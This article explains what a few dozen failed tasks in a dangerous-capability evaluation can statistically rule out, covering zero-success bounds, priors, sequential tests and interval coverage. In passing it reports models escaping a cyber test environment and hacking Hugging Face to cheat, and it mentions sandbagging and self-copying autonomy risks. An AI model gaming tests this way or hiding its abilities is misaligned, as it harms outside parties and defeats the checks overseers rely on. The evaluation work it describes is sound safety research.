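# Drawing conclusions from dangerous capability evaluations with only dozens of tasks

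## What a small capability evaluation measures

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help a person, or the model itself, cause severe harm. Developers and government institutes mostly test whether models can break into computer systems, help with biological weapons, or complete long technical tasks without human help. Many of these evaluations are small, with a few dozen problems that the model attempts several times each.

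Suppose an evaluator has 30 hacking problems and lets a model try each one 10 times, starting afresh each time with the same tools and computing budget. All 300 tries fail, and the evaluator concludes that the model cannot carry out cyberattacks. How well the failures support that conclusion depends on what the 30 problems represent and how hard the evaluator tried to get the model to succeed.

A task is one problem with its own environment and scoring rule, and an attempt is one independent run of the model on one task. All the tasks for one capability make up the task set. The example therefore has 30 tasks and 300 attempts. The distinction matters because an evaluator learns a lot about one task from ten attempts at it, but little about any other task. Tasks so similar that their outcomes tend to match form a task family. For example, if six puzzles all depend on the same flaw in a login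 page, a model that knows how to exploit it will probably solve all six. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a study from the nonprofit evaluator METR, corrects for this by weighting each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of nine counts for as much as three unrelated tasks.

The success rate is the probability that one attempt succeeds, either on a single task or averaged over several. A model that averages 30% on 30 tasks might solve nine of them every time and the other 21 never, or it might have a 30% chance on each. Evaluators distinguish these cases with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Given ten attempts at each task, the first model would still solve nine, while the second would solve about 29 on average. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier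 AI Models* covers the same ambiguity in its list of common questions, which includes whether a "2-hour" score means that a model can do half of all two-hour tasks or has a 50% chance on each.

### What the tasks look like, and why there are so few

The usual cyber task is a capture-the-flag challenge. The evaluator hides a "flag", typically a random string, inside a target system, and the model has to find and use a weakness to reach it. The model either gets the flag or does not, so a program can score the result, which is much of the reason Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, like the format. Cyber ranges are larger tasks that simulate whole networks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes one, The Last Ones, in which the model must steal data from a protected database on a simulated corporate network. The attack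 takes 32 steps, grouped into 9 milestones, but it counts as one task. The data cover five runs. With an all-or-nothing score, a run that stalled at the eighth milestone would get the same zero as a run that never reached the first. For that reason Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, prefer evaluations that record partial progress.

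A set of cyber tasks on which a current model scores zero would have to be hard. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that the length of the cyber tasks leading models can complete alone had been doubling every few months, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS.

Biology is harder to test directly, because evaluators cannot let an amateur try to make a pathogen with a model's help. Instead, they ask the model multiple-choice questions about laboratory procedures, have specialists grade its written answers, or run trials that compare people working with and without it. Autonomy tasks are mostly ordinary technical work. In the METR study, they range from fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, which takes a skilled person 9 minutes, to making a program for testing trading strategies run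 30 times faster, which takes 8 hours. These tasks are harmless in themselves, but the concern is that a model that can finish long projects alone could also copy itself and adapt outside human control.

Good tasks of this kind are expensive, and a large part of the cost is the human baseline, a record of how skilled people do on the same task. Kwa and colleagues had 170 tasks, a large set for the field, and drew on more than 800 baselines totalling 2,529 hours. But 66 of those tasks take a person 30 seconds or less. On the longer ones, people made 558 attempts and succeeded in 286, so about half the attempts produced no completion time. The researchers had to estimate the time for 21 tasks. A paid contributor describes one such case in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (HCAST is METR's main collection of software tasks). Nobody completed a baseline for his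 task, and METR based its estimate mainly on the hours his own playtester reported, although both men earned more if the reported hours were higher. In a reply to the post, one of the METR researchers wrote that the team had made the fewest tasks it could get away with and had already spent over $150,000 on baselining.

Even a set of 170 tasks can include few of the most informative length. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's tasks lay between one and four hours, the range that mattered for the leading models of 2025. Longer tasks cost even more to baseline. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so a single baseline for a 160-hour task costs $8,000 or more, as Lee calculated in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to take part. Evaluators also cannot yet leave the design of evaluations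 to models. When METR had models design new evaluations for its November 2026 update, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Four questions behind one result

The evaluator's sentence about the 300 failures is a claim of absence: a statement that a model lacks a capability, or has it only below some stated level. A reader could take it as an answer to any of these questions:

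- How often does the model succeed on these 30 tasks?
- How often would it succeed on the population of tasks, the wider class that the 30 are meant to represent?
- Is any dangerous task within its reach?
- How hard a task can it manage?

In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because they also depend on which questions happened to be included in the test. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, illustrates this with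 real models.

An average score does not show whether a model can complete any dangerous task at all, which matters because attackers do not pick targets at random. How hard a task the model can manage is a separate question, and answering it requires a scale of difficulty. METR uses the time a skilled human takes. Its measure, the time horizon, is the length of task at which a model is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. The time horizon is not an upper limit on what a model can do. In the METR study, OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, had a time horizon of about 110 minutes but completed several tasks that take people more than four hours, over twice as long.

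The answers can differ completely. Suppose the population is the weak points in the networks of mid-sized companies, and one in twenty of them is a badly configured storage server. The model gets into such servers in nine attempts out of ten and fails on every other kind of weak point. By chance, the 30 tasks include no storage server. The model's success rate on these tasks is then zero, and another thousand attempts at them would not change that, but its success rate across the population is 4.5%. It can also perform a dangerous task reliably, since an intruder who uses it to scan many companies and attack only those with a badly configured server succeeds 90% of the time. As for difficulty, suppose an expert needs 20 minutes for the storage server and at least a day for each of the 30 tasks. The test then shows only that the model's limit is somewhere under a day, which could mean 20 minutes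 or six hours. It would be wrong to conclude from the 300 failures that the model cannot carry out cyberattacks.

### From a score to a release

Developers run these tests to inform a decision, usually whether to release a model and with what safeguards. They begin with a threat model, which describes who might do what harm with the model's help. In an example from Goemans and colleagues, a person without technical training uses an AI system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, performing as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next skill level up. Developers use the threat model to set a capability threshold, which Shah and colleagues define as the level at which access to the model would significantly enhance someone's ability to cause severe harm, compared with existing tools.

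Nobody can measure that level directly, so the evaluator chooses proxy tasks, which are concrete problems where performance should correlate with the capability that matters. The evaluator then picks a score on them to represent the threshold. This again requires human baselines, because the score that would mean real help to the untrained person depends on how that person and the apprentice would do on the same tasks with only an internet search.

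Developers also leave a safety margin, because a model in training may cross the threshold between tests. Shah and colleagues describe the usual practice as setting the alarm at a score below the threshold, with the gap measured in months or in "effective compute" (the scale of training, adjusted for better methods), to leave time to prepare safeguards. If the model stays below the alarm, the developer can make an inability argument that the model could not cause the harm even with every restriction removed, so its release needs no special safeguards against that harm. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out the standard form of this argument. A team of experts playing the attacker lists strategies for causing unacceptable outcomes, then designs proxy tasks that any model capable of carrying out those strategies could also do. The developer then shows that the model fails these tasks even after fine-tuning,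 which is extra training on examples of the work.

The argument depends mostly on the words "such that". In the 30-by-10 example the model scores zero, which is below any threshold one could set, so the conclusion rests entirely on the choice of tasks. Failing a proxy task implies inability only if the real harm requires the same skill at the same level or higher. Thirty very hard puzzles from a professional hacking contest would be a poor choice, because a model could fail them all and still be good enough at the cruder work that some real break-ins need. Goemans and colleagues therefore want developers to test at least the easiest threat models, those that require the least sophisticated capabilities. They also warn that commercial pressure could tempt evaluators to choose tasks on which the model does badly.

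A proxy can also measure a related skill instead of the intended one. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful* (2025) gives the example of a cyber task built around a known flaw, which can show that a model can exploit that flaw but not that it could have discovered a new one. Failure on such a task is also weak evidence about whether the model can discover flaws.

### Why a failure is weaker evidence than a success

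One success among the 300 attempts would have shown that the model can do that task, at least occasionally and with those tools, even if every later attempt failed. The evaluator would still have to check that the success was genuine. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped from their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat. A flag won that way is no evidence that the model can do the intended task, though the break-in is fairly good evidence of hacking ability.

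*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports the researcher Luca Righetti's view that a model which fails a dangerous capability evaluation is likely to be safe in that respect, while a model which passes is not necessarily dangerous. There is evidence for the second claim. In a study cited by CSIS, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. But writing a protocol is a proxy for doing the practical work, which is much harder, and a laboratory trial of mid-2025 models with 153 participants found no significant effect on whether people completed that work.

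Conclusions from a failed attempt hold only if the failure reflects what the model can do, and failures have many possible causes. The model may be unable to do the task, or it may be able to but succeed only one time in fifty. The task may be broken. The model may also have refused to attempt it, or underperformed on purpose (sandbagging). *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical definition on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", and distinguishes this competence from the system's performance on a particular test.

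The trouble is often poor elicitation. Elicitation is the work of getting a model's best performance through tools, prompts, training and computing budget. Shah and colleagues cite work by Glazunov and Brand, who raised scores on a cybersecurity benchmark up to 20-fold, largely by letting the model use tools and reason step by step. If the model had no such help in the 300 attempts, its zero successes would reflect the evaluator's set-up as much as the model's ability.

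*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating evaluation results as lower bounds on what a model can do, and keeping conservative safety margins. This is sensible, but a decision to release a model because it lacks a dangerous capability needs an upper bound. To establish one, the evaluator has to rule out each explanation for the model's failures other than inability. Having people solve the same tasks shows that the tasks work. Transcripts reveal refusals, and fine-tuning helps check for weak elicitation and sandbagging. Bad luck is the only cause whose possible size the evaluator can calculate from the counts of successes and failures alone.

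## What zero successes can rule out

Surgeons faced the same problem in the early years of keyhole surgery. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) used reports on appendix and gallbladder operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb through damage to a major blood vessel to calculate how high the true risk could still be. The upper limit ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the number of operations in the report. One of the reports had already called the keyhole technique the method of choice. The formula came from *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983), and it works just as well for an AI model that has failed every task.

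### From a run of failures to an upper bound

Suppose an evaluator draws 30 tasks at random from some population and lets the model attempt each task once. Each attempt is then an independent trial with the same probability of success, p, the model's average success rate across the population. One trial fails with probability 1 − p, so n trials all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. If the success rate is 1%, the probability that all 30 attempts fail is 74%. If the rate is 20%, that probability is about 0.1%.

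Somewhere between those two rates, the run of failures becomes too unlikely to believe. By convention statisticians put the limit at 5%, and the upper bound is the rate at which the observed run would have exactly that probability:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model has zero successes in 30 trials, the evaluator can exclude success rates above 9.5% at 95% confidence, because at any higher rate the model would have had at least one success more than 95% of the time. Lower rates, including zero, remain possible.

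The rule of three is a shortcut for the same calculation. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. The shortcut slightly overestimates the bound when n is small. Browne found that 3/(n + 1.7) is within about 1% of the exact bound for n ≥ 3 (*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*).

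| Trials, all failed | Rule of three | Exact 95% upper bound | Upper end of two-sided 95% interval | Chance of this result if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% | 30.8% | 90% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% | 11.6% | 74% |
| 40 | 7.5% | 7.2% | 8.8% | 67% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% | 3.6% | 37% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 5% |

Thirty failures therefore support a claim such as "the model succeeds on fewer than about one in ten tasks of this kind", but not "the model cannot do this". An attacker who tries 100 companies with a model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of getting into at least one of them, if the attempts are independent. To exclude a rate of 1%, the evaluator needs 299 failures in a row, because a model with that rate would still have a slightly more than 5% chance of failing all of 298 attempts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur,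 2026) gives the same number for tests that send a model adversarial prompts and count the harmful answers, and 2,995 for a rate of 0.1%. Running a prompt costs almost nothing, but a hacking task with its own simulated network and human baseline costs much more.

The fourth column is included because reports do not always say whether their limit is one-sided or two-sided. A two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% error at each end, so its upper end is the value of p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.025. For 30 failures in 30 tasks, this is 11.6%, compared with 9.5% for the one-sided bound. The one-sided bound is the natural choice because the lower end is zero in any case and a claim of absence concerns only the upper end. An evaluator who prefers the two-sided interval would need 37 tasks, all failed, to bring its upper end down to 9.5%.

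The error bar most people learn first doesn't work when there are no successes. It uses the standard error of the observed success rate, which is then zero, so the interval runs from 0 to 0. In *Much Ado About Almost Nothing*, Looney and McCracken (2012) applied eight other methods to a medical device that had not failed in 70 trials and got upper limits on its failure rate from 3.2% to 5.8%. They preferred the exact bound, which was 4.2%, partly because its stated confidence is reliable.

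If one of the 30 attempts succeeds, the upper bound must allow for either zero or one success, so it solves (1 − p)^30 + 30p(1 − p)^29 = 0.05. This gives 14.9%, about one and a half times the bound for zero successes. To exclude a 1% rate despite one success, the evaluator would need 473 trials instead of 299. Cook's *First time seeing a rare event* puts the 95% interval after one success in N trials at roughly 0.1/N to 4.7/N, which no longer includes zero. A single genuine success therefore disproves the claim that a model never succeeds but only moderately weakens the claim that it rarely does.

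### What the evaluator believed beforehand

The 95% describes how often the method is right over many uses, not the probability that this particular model's rate is below 9.5%. To get that probability, the evaluator needs a prior, which sets out how plausible each rate was before the test.

The simplest prior is the uniform one, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. With this prior, after n failures and no successes, the rate has a 95% probability of being below about 3/(n + 1) (Jovanovic and Levy, 1997). For 30 failures the exact figure is 9.2%, close to the ordinary bound. In *Reconciling Bayesian and Frequentist Evidence in the One-Sided Testing Problem*, Casella and Berger (1987) showed that Bayesian and frequentist conclusions can often be reconciled when the question is whether a quantity lies above or below some value.

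With a prior, the evaluator can also predict future results. Under the uniform prior, a model that has failed all 30 tasks has a 49% chance of at least one success on the next 30 from the same population. The rule of three gives an upper limit on the event rate, and Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, warn against reading the "three" as an upper limit on the number of events in a future sample.

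A uniform prior gives even odds, before any testing, that the model solves more than half of all tasks. Few evaluators of very hard tasks would believe that, even though the prior looks neutral. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for people who want to assume little, puts more weight near 0 and 100%, and it lowers the bound for 30 failures to about 6.2%. The two priors would nearly agree if there were plenty of successes and failures, but with no successes the bound still depends on which prior is chosen.

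Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, recommend using real prior knowledge. Their example is a new contrast agent for X-rays, given to 167 patients without a serious reaction. By the rule of three, the risk could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's known risk of 0.15%. But if doctors had expected the new agent to be about as safe as the old one, with a 95% chance that its risk was below 0.75%, they should be 95% sure after the 167 patients that the risk is below 0.11%.

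An AI evaluator could also base a prior on results from earlier models. Jovanovic and Levy give a simple upper bound for this, 3/(n + b), where a larger b represents a stronger expectation of failure. With b = 20, which corresponds to an expected success rate of just under 5%, the bound after 30 failures in 30 tasks falls from 10% to 6%. But evaluators test a new model because it may be better than the old ones. If a new training method has produced a jump in ability, a prior based on the previous generation will hide part of it. Winkler and colleagues would answer that the evaluator should include that possibility in the prior and publish the whole resulting distribution instead of one cautious figure. That is fair, but the developer and regulator may then disagree about the prior, and the developer has an interest in one that favors low success rates.

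People who start with different odds can still agree on how far the result should shift them. Kaur measures this shift with the likelihood ratio, the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Thirty failures are five times as probable at a success rate of 5% as at 10%, so everyone should divide their odds on the higher rate by five. If the rates are 0.5% and 1%, the same 30 failures lower the odds on the higher rate by only 14%. How large a shift is enough depends on the stakes. In one of Kaur's examples, a regulator starts from even odds and regards releasing an unsafe model as 100 times worse than an unnecessary delay. The regulator should want the odds to shift by a factor of 100, which takes 915 failures if the two rates are 0.5% and 1%.

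### A threshold fixed in advance

An evaluator who has to make a decision can also choose a threshold success rate before the test and then check whether the results exclude it. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) puts claims of absence in this form. The evaluator starts by assuming that the model's success rate is at or above the threshold, and rejects this assumption only if a model exactly at the threshold would have at most a 5% chance of getting this few successes or fewer.

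This approach reverses the usual burden of proof. It assumes that the capability is present, and a small test is not enough to reject that assumption. Most significance tests start by assuming there is no effect, which a small study tends not to reject. If evaluators tested for dangerous capabilities that way, the easiest way to find a model safe would be to run very few tasks.

For a threshold of 10%, 29 failures with no successes are enough to rule out a success rate that high at the 5% significance level, because 0.9^29 is 4.7% while 0.9^28 is 5.2%. The 4.7% is the risk of false reassurance, the chance that a model right at the threshold fails all 29 tasks and passes as harmless. The evaluator also needs to know the test's power, which is how often a model below the threshold will pass. A model with a true success rate of 1% fails all 29 tasks only 75% of the time. In the other 25% of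 cases it succeeds at least once, and the evaluator cannot rule out a 10% success rate.

A larger test that tolerates a success or two has more power at the same risk of false reassurance:

| Tasks | Successes allowed | Passes if true rate is 10% | Passes if true rate is 5% | Passes if true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 4.7% | 23% | 75% |
| 46 | 1 | 4.8% | 32% | 92% |
| 61 | 2 | 4.9% | 41% | 98% |

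Even with 61 tasks, a model whose true success rate is half the threshold usually does not pass, so a test of this size can reliably clear only models far below the threshold.

"Power" can be confusing because it also commonly means the chance of detecting an effect that exists. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses it this way when it says simulated attack scenarios should keep enough statistical power to detect meaningful effects. Kaur shows that excluding a 1% rate for one model takes 299 prompts, but an 80% chance of detecting the difference between one model's 1% rate and another's 0.5% rate takes about 3,679 prompts per model.

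Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive exact tests and power curves for small samples and apply them to published evaluations. Several widely cited reports that a model lacks a capability are underpowered at the thresholds their policy claims imply. This is almost unavoidable with small task sets. If the claim implies a threshold of 1% and the evaluator has 30 tasks, the test has zero power, because a model with a 1% success rate would still fail all 30 tasks 74% of the time. No result could have justified the claim, and the evaluator could have worked that out before running the model. The evaluation may still support a weaker claim, such as that the success rate is below 10%.

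### Adding tasks and stopping early

Suppose the model solves one of the 29 tasks. The evaluator suspects a fluke and adds 17 tasks, because the 46-task test allows one success. If the model solves none of the added tasks, it passes. This gives the model two chances to pass, which raises the risk of false reassurance from 4.7% to 7.2%. If the evaluator is also willing to extend the test to 61 tasks after a second success, the risk rises to 9.0%. The 2025 paper *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, on comparing robot control programs, warns that extending a test in this way is a form of accidental p-hacking, which means reanalysing or adding data until the result looks significant.

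Sequential tests let the evaluator look at the results after every trial without raising the risk of false reassurance. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi base theirs on the sequential probability ratio test, which keeps a running comparison of two hypotheses. For example, the hypotheses might be true success rates of 10% and 1%. A failure is 1.1 times as probable at 1% as at 10% (0.99 divided by 0.90), so each failure multiplies the ratio by 1.1. Each success divides it by 10. If the evaluator declares the capability absent only when the ratio reaches 20, the risk of false reassurance cannot exceed one in 20, however long the test goes on. An unbroken run of failures reaches that threshold after 32 tasks. With one success, it takes 56 failures. The full test also has a lower limit, at which the evaluator stops trying to show absence.

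Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that the test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the model lacks the capability, with no loss in its guarantees. This helps an evaluator who would otherwise plan for 46 or 61 tasks to get decent power, but not one who has only 10 or 20. No procedure with a 5% risk of false reassurance can exclude a 10% success rate after fewer than 29 straight failures, because a model with that rate would fail every task in a shorter run more than 5% of the time.

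In a 46-task test that allows one success, the evaluator can stop at the second success because the remaining tasks can't change the result. *Early Detection of Treatments Side Effect* (2024) describes a similar test for vaccines, which ends as soon as a set number of patients have had the side effect and has the same power as the full-length version.

### Several capabilities at once

Developers usually test for more than one dangerous capability. Suppose an evaluator has five task sets of 30 tasks each, the model fails every task, and the evaluator reports an upper bound of 9.5% on the success rate for each capability. Each bound has a 5% risk of being too low. If all five true rates were just above 9.5% and the tests were independent, there would be a 23% chance (1 − 0.95^5) that at least one set would produce 30 failures.

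The Bonferroni correction, one of two corrections that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply, divides the permitted risk of error by the number of capabilities. With five capabilities, each bound is allowed a 1% risk instead of 5%, so the equation becomes (1 − p)^30 = 0.01 and the bound rises from 9.5% to 14.2%. The evaluator can then be 95% confident that all five bounds hold. The evaluator would need 44 tasks per capability to get each bound below 10% again, or 220 tasks in total instead of 150.

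Their other correction, due to Simes, is less strict when all the results point the same way. If the true success rate is 10%, the probability of 30 failures in a row is 4.2%. Bonferroni requires 1% or less from each test, so none of the five results is significant. The Simes method sorts the five probabilities and compares the largest with 5%, the next with 4% and so on down to 1%. Only one needs to meet its threshold, and here the largest does, because 4.2% is below 5%. This refutes only the hypothesis that all five rates are at or above 10%, but Hochberg's later extension of the method allows a separate conclusion about each capability if the tests are independent.

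Some decisions need no correction, such as a developer's decision to release the model only if it passes all five tests. Suppose the model has one of the five capabilities at or above the threshold rate. It can be released by mistake only if it passes the test for that capability, which happens at most 5% of the time no matter how many other tests there are. The correction matters when a report makes five separate claims and readers want to rely on every one.

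### Trials that fail together

All of these calculations multiply probabilities, which is correct only if the trials are independent. Repeated attempts at the same task are not independent draws from the population of tasks. In the earlier example of 30 tasks with ten attempts each, using 300 in the formula excludes an average success rate of 1% on those 30 tasks. For the wider population, there are only 30 independent draws, so the bound is 9.5%, and it should be higher still if several tasks belong to one family.

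The same caution applies to human testers who adjust their approach as they go. Kaur counts an expert's whole campaign as one trial, even if it includes a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones.

A single fault in the set-up can make every trial fail. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a tool the model needs is broken and nobody has noticed. Then the probability of zero successes is at least 10%, even for a model that is excellent at hacking, however many tasks the evaluator adds. Because that probability never falls to 5%, the evaluator cannot exclude any success rate at 95% confidence. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, similarly advises that when drug trials report no side effects, reviewers should ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them before asking how many patients took part.

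An evaluator can check the set-up by running a positive control, a model already known to have the capability, through the same tasks with the same tools. If the control succeeds often, the set-up can detect the capability. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models, but almost none report how often their tests detect the capability in them.

### Tasks that designers pick by hand

The formula also assumes that the evaluator drew the tasks at random from the population named in the claim. Random drawing protects against the kind of gap in the earlier example, where one weak point in twenty was a badly configured storage server that the model could break into 90% of the time. A random set of 30 tasks has a 21% chance of including no such server, but the statistical conclusion would still be correct, because the model's true success rate across the population was 4.5%, below the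 bound of 9.5%. If such servers made up 40% of the population, the true rate would be 36%, and a random set of 30 tasks would almost certainly include some.

In practice, designers choose the tasks. They might leave out the storage servers because the servers are too easy to be interesting, or because they took the tasks from a professional hacking contest that had none. Then the model scores zero whether the servers make up 5% of real targets or 40%, and the formula gives a bound of 9.5% in both cases. More tasks chosen the same way would lower the bound without making it more accurate. Kaur makes the general point that without an assumption linking the tested cases to the real ones, zero events in the test place no upper limit on the rate outside it.

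The worst-case success rate depends on how much of the population the tasks represent. If the 30 tasks are as good as a random sample from 95% of it, and nothing is known about the rest, the worst case is a 9.5% success rate on the first part and 100% on the second, or 14% overall. If the tasks represent only 80% of the population, the worst case is about 28%. These coverage figures are guesses, but stating them gives critics specific numbers to dispute.

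Hand-picking can also make a result more convincing. If designers choose tasks that are easier for the model than the real thing, and the model still fails, its success rate on the real thing should be lower than the bound. But it is hard to judge which tasks are easier for a model. A task that takes a human expert a day may be easy for a model that remembers the relevant manual, and some tasks that are quick for the expert are hard for the model.

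Zero successes are harder to interpret when testers adapt to earlier results. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues study audits, typically of 10 to 50 cases, in which the auditor uses earlier results to pick each case and decide when to stop. A skilled auditor who hunts for weaknesses and finds none may have learned more than a random sample would show, but (1 − p)^n no longer measures how much. Zhou and colleagues propose a separate testing framework for such audits.

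A partial solution is to divide the population into types, such as web applications, storage servers and industrial controllers, and to draw tasks at random within each. This guarantees that no listed type is missing, but it provides little evidence about any one type. With five types and six tasks in each, six failures on one type rule out only success rates above 39% for that type, and an attacker can choose the type on which the model does best. Often there is also no list to draw from. An evaluator can sample from a public catalogue of software flaws, but the conclusion then applies only to that catalogue, not to flaws nobody has found yet.

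The formula always produces an upper bound, but only on a success rate for one population and one set-up. This is why *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) can list an inability to establish upper bounds on capabilities among the basic limits of evaluations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise concludes that current tests are generally not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. If designers picked all 30 tasks by hand, then without further assumptions about the population, the 300 failures support only the conclusion that the model's average success rate on these 30 tasks, with these tools, is below 1%, given independent attempts. Any wider claim needs an argument about how the tasks relate to real attacks.

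## Simulation tests of error bars on small task sets

Evaluators who put error bars on a success rate rarely use the exact bound. They cannot tell from their own results whether their method is reliable, because nobody knows the model's true success rate. In a simulation, the researcher picks the true rate, generates thousands of sets of results from it and calculates an interval from each set. The share of intervals that contain the true rate is the method's coverage. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage, and one with 80% coverage misses the true rate four times as often as it should.

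### Error bars with no width

The usual interval is the observed success rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For n tasks and an observed rate p̂, the standard error is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). The 1.96 comes from the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. If a model solves 9 of 30 tasks, the interval runs from 14% to 46%, which is reasonable. If it solves one, the interval runs from −3% to 10%, even though a success rate can't be negative. If it solves none, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%.

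The bootstrap, a popular alternative, fails in the same way. It draws 30 results at random from the 30 observed ones, putting each back before drawing the next, and calculates their success rate. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of these rates form the interval. But when all 30 observed results are failures, every new set is all failures too, and the interval again runs from 0 to 0. The t-interval, which many textbooks recommend for small samples, multiplies the standard error by 2.05 instead of 1.96 for 30 tasks, but the standard error is still zero, so the interval is the same.

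Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, examined real results from a 20-question benchmark in which models spell out strings of letters with 26 tools, one for each letter. Some of the usual error bars went below 0% or above 100%, and others had zero width.

The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error from each candidate true rate instead of the observed one. It includes every candidate within 1.96 of those standard errors of the observed rate. For 30 tasks, a true rate of 5% has a standard error of 4 percentage points. An observed rate of zero is 1.3 standard errors below that, so the interval includes 5%. With no successes, the upper end is z²/(n + z²), where n is the number of tasks and z is 1.96, or 11.4% for 30 tasks. The Clopper-Pearson interval is the two-sided version of the exact bound.

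### How often the intervals miss

Bowyer and colleagues compared these methods on simulated data. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 100%, then generated 200 sets of results for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 tasks). At 100 tasks, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and they did worse on smaller sets.

Part of the shortfall comes from cases where the model fails every task or passes every task, which give the usual interval no width. If all true rates are equally likely, then every number of successes from 0 to N is equally likely too, so these two outcomes have a combined probability of 2/(N + 1). They alone make the interval miss the true rate 2% of the time at 100 tasks, 6% at 30, 18% at 10 and 50% at 3.

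The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior covered the true rate close to 95% of the time at every task-set size. The Clopper-Pearson interval covered it more than 95% of the time, which means it was wider than necessary on average. The Bayesian interval's average coverage had to be 95%, because the simulated rates came from the same distribution as its prior. The extra runs with other distributions are therefore a fairer test. In those runs, the Bayesian intervals were too wide on small sets, but the problem faded fairly quickly as the number of tasks grew.

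The paper is partly a reply to Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, wanted evaluators to treat a benchmark as an experiment whose questions are a random sample from a larger population, and to report a standard error with every score. He based the standard error on the central limit theorem, but specified "a large number of questions". After working through an example, he suggested at least 1,000 for new evaluations. Bowyer and colleagues agree that the theorem works well with thousands of questions, so the two papers conflict mainly when someone applies Miller's formulas to a few dozen tasks. The formulas are still in use, and *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that implements them.

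Even a large number of tasks does not make the usual 95% interval reliable if successes are rare. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the interval's coverage for a true rate of 0.5%. Coverage rises to 94.5% at 591 trials, then falls to 79.2% at 592. It drops because the interval after a single success, a common result at that rate, reaches just above 0.5% with 591 trials and just below it with 592. For any fixed number of trials, coverage falls to zero as the true rate approaches zero.

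### More extreme success rates

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested rates closer to the extremes. The study introduces evalstats, a Python package that chooses a statistical method automatically and reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. For pass-or-fail data, Arawjo used 12 true rates from 2% to 98%, seven of them within 10 points of either end, and simulated 2,000 data sets for each combination of rate and data set size. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals, averaged over the 12 rates, and its last column gives the lowest coverage for any single combination.

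| Method | 15 items | 30 items | 50 items | 80 items | 100 items | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 69.4% | 79.7% | 87.8% | 90.4% | 91.4% | 16.6% |
| t-interval | 72.2% | 83.5% | 87.8% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 16.6% |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.2% | 96.0% | 94.6% | 90.8% |

The worst case matters more than the averages here, because an evaluator testing for a rare capability should expect error bars to perform near their worst. A model with a 2% success rate has an 82% chance of failing all ten tasks in a set of ten. When it does, the bootstrap and the t-interval have zero width and miss the true rate.

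The averages depend on which rates the researcher includes. Arawjo also drew small random subsets from large sets of real benchmark results and treated the score on the full set as the true score. With 15 items, the bootstrap interval contained the true score 85.5% of the time instead of 69.4%. Arawjo still strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items, and evalstats uses the Wilson interval for a single pass-or-fail score.

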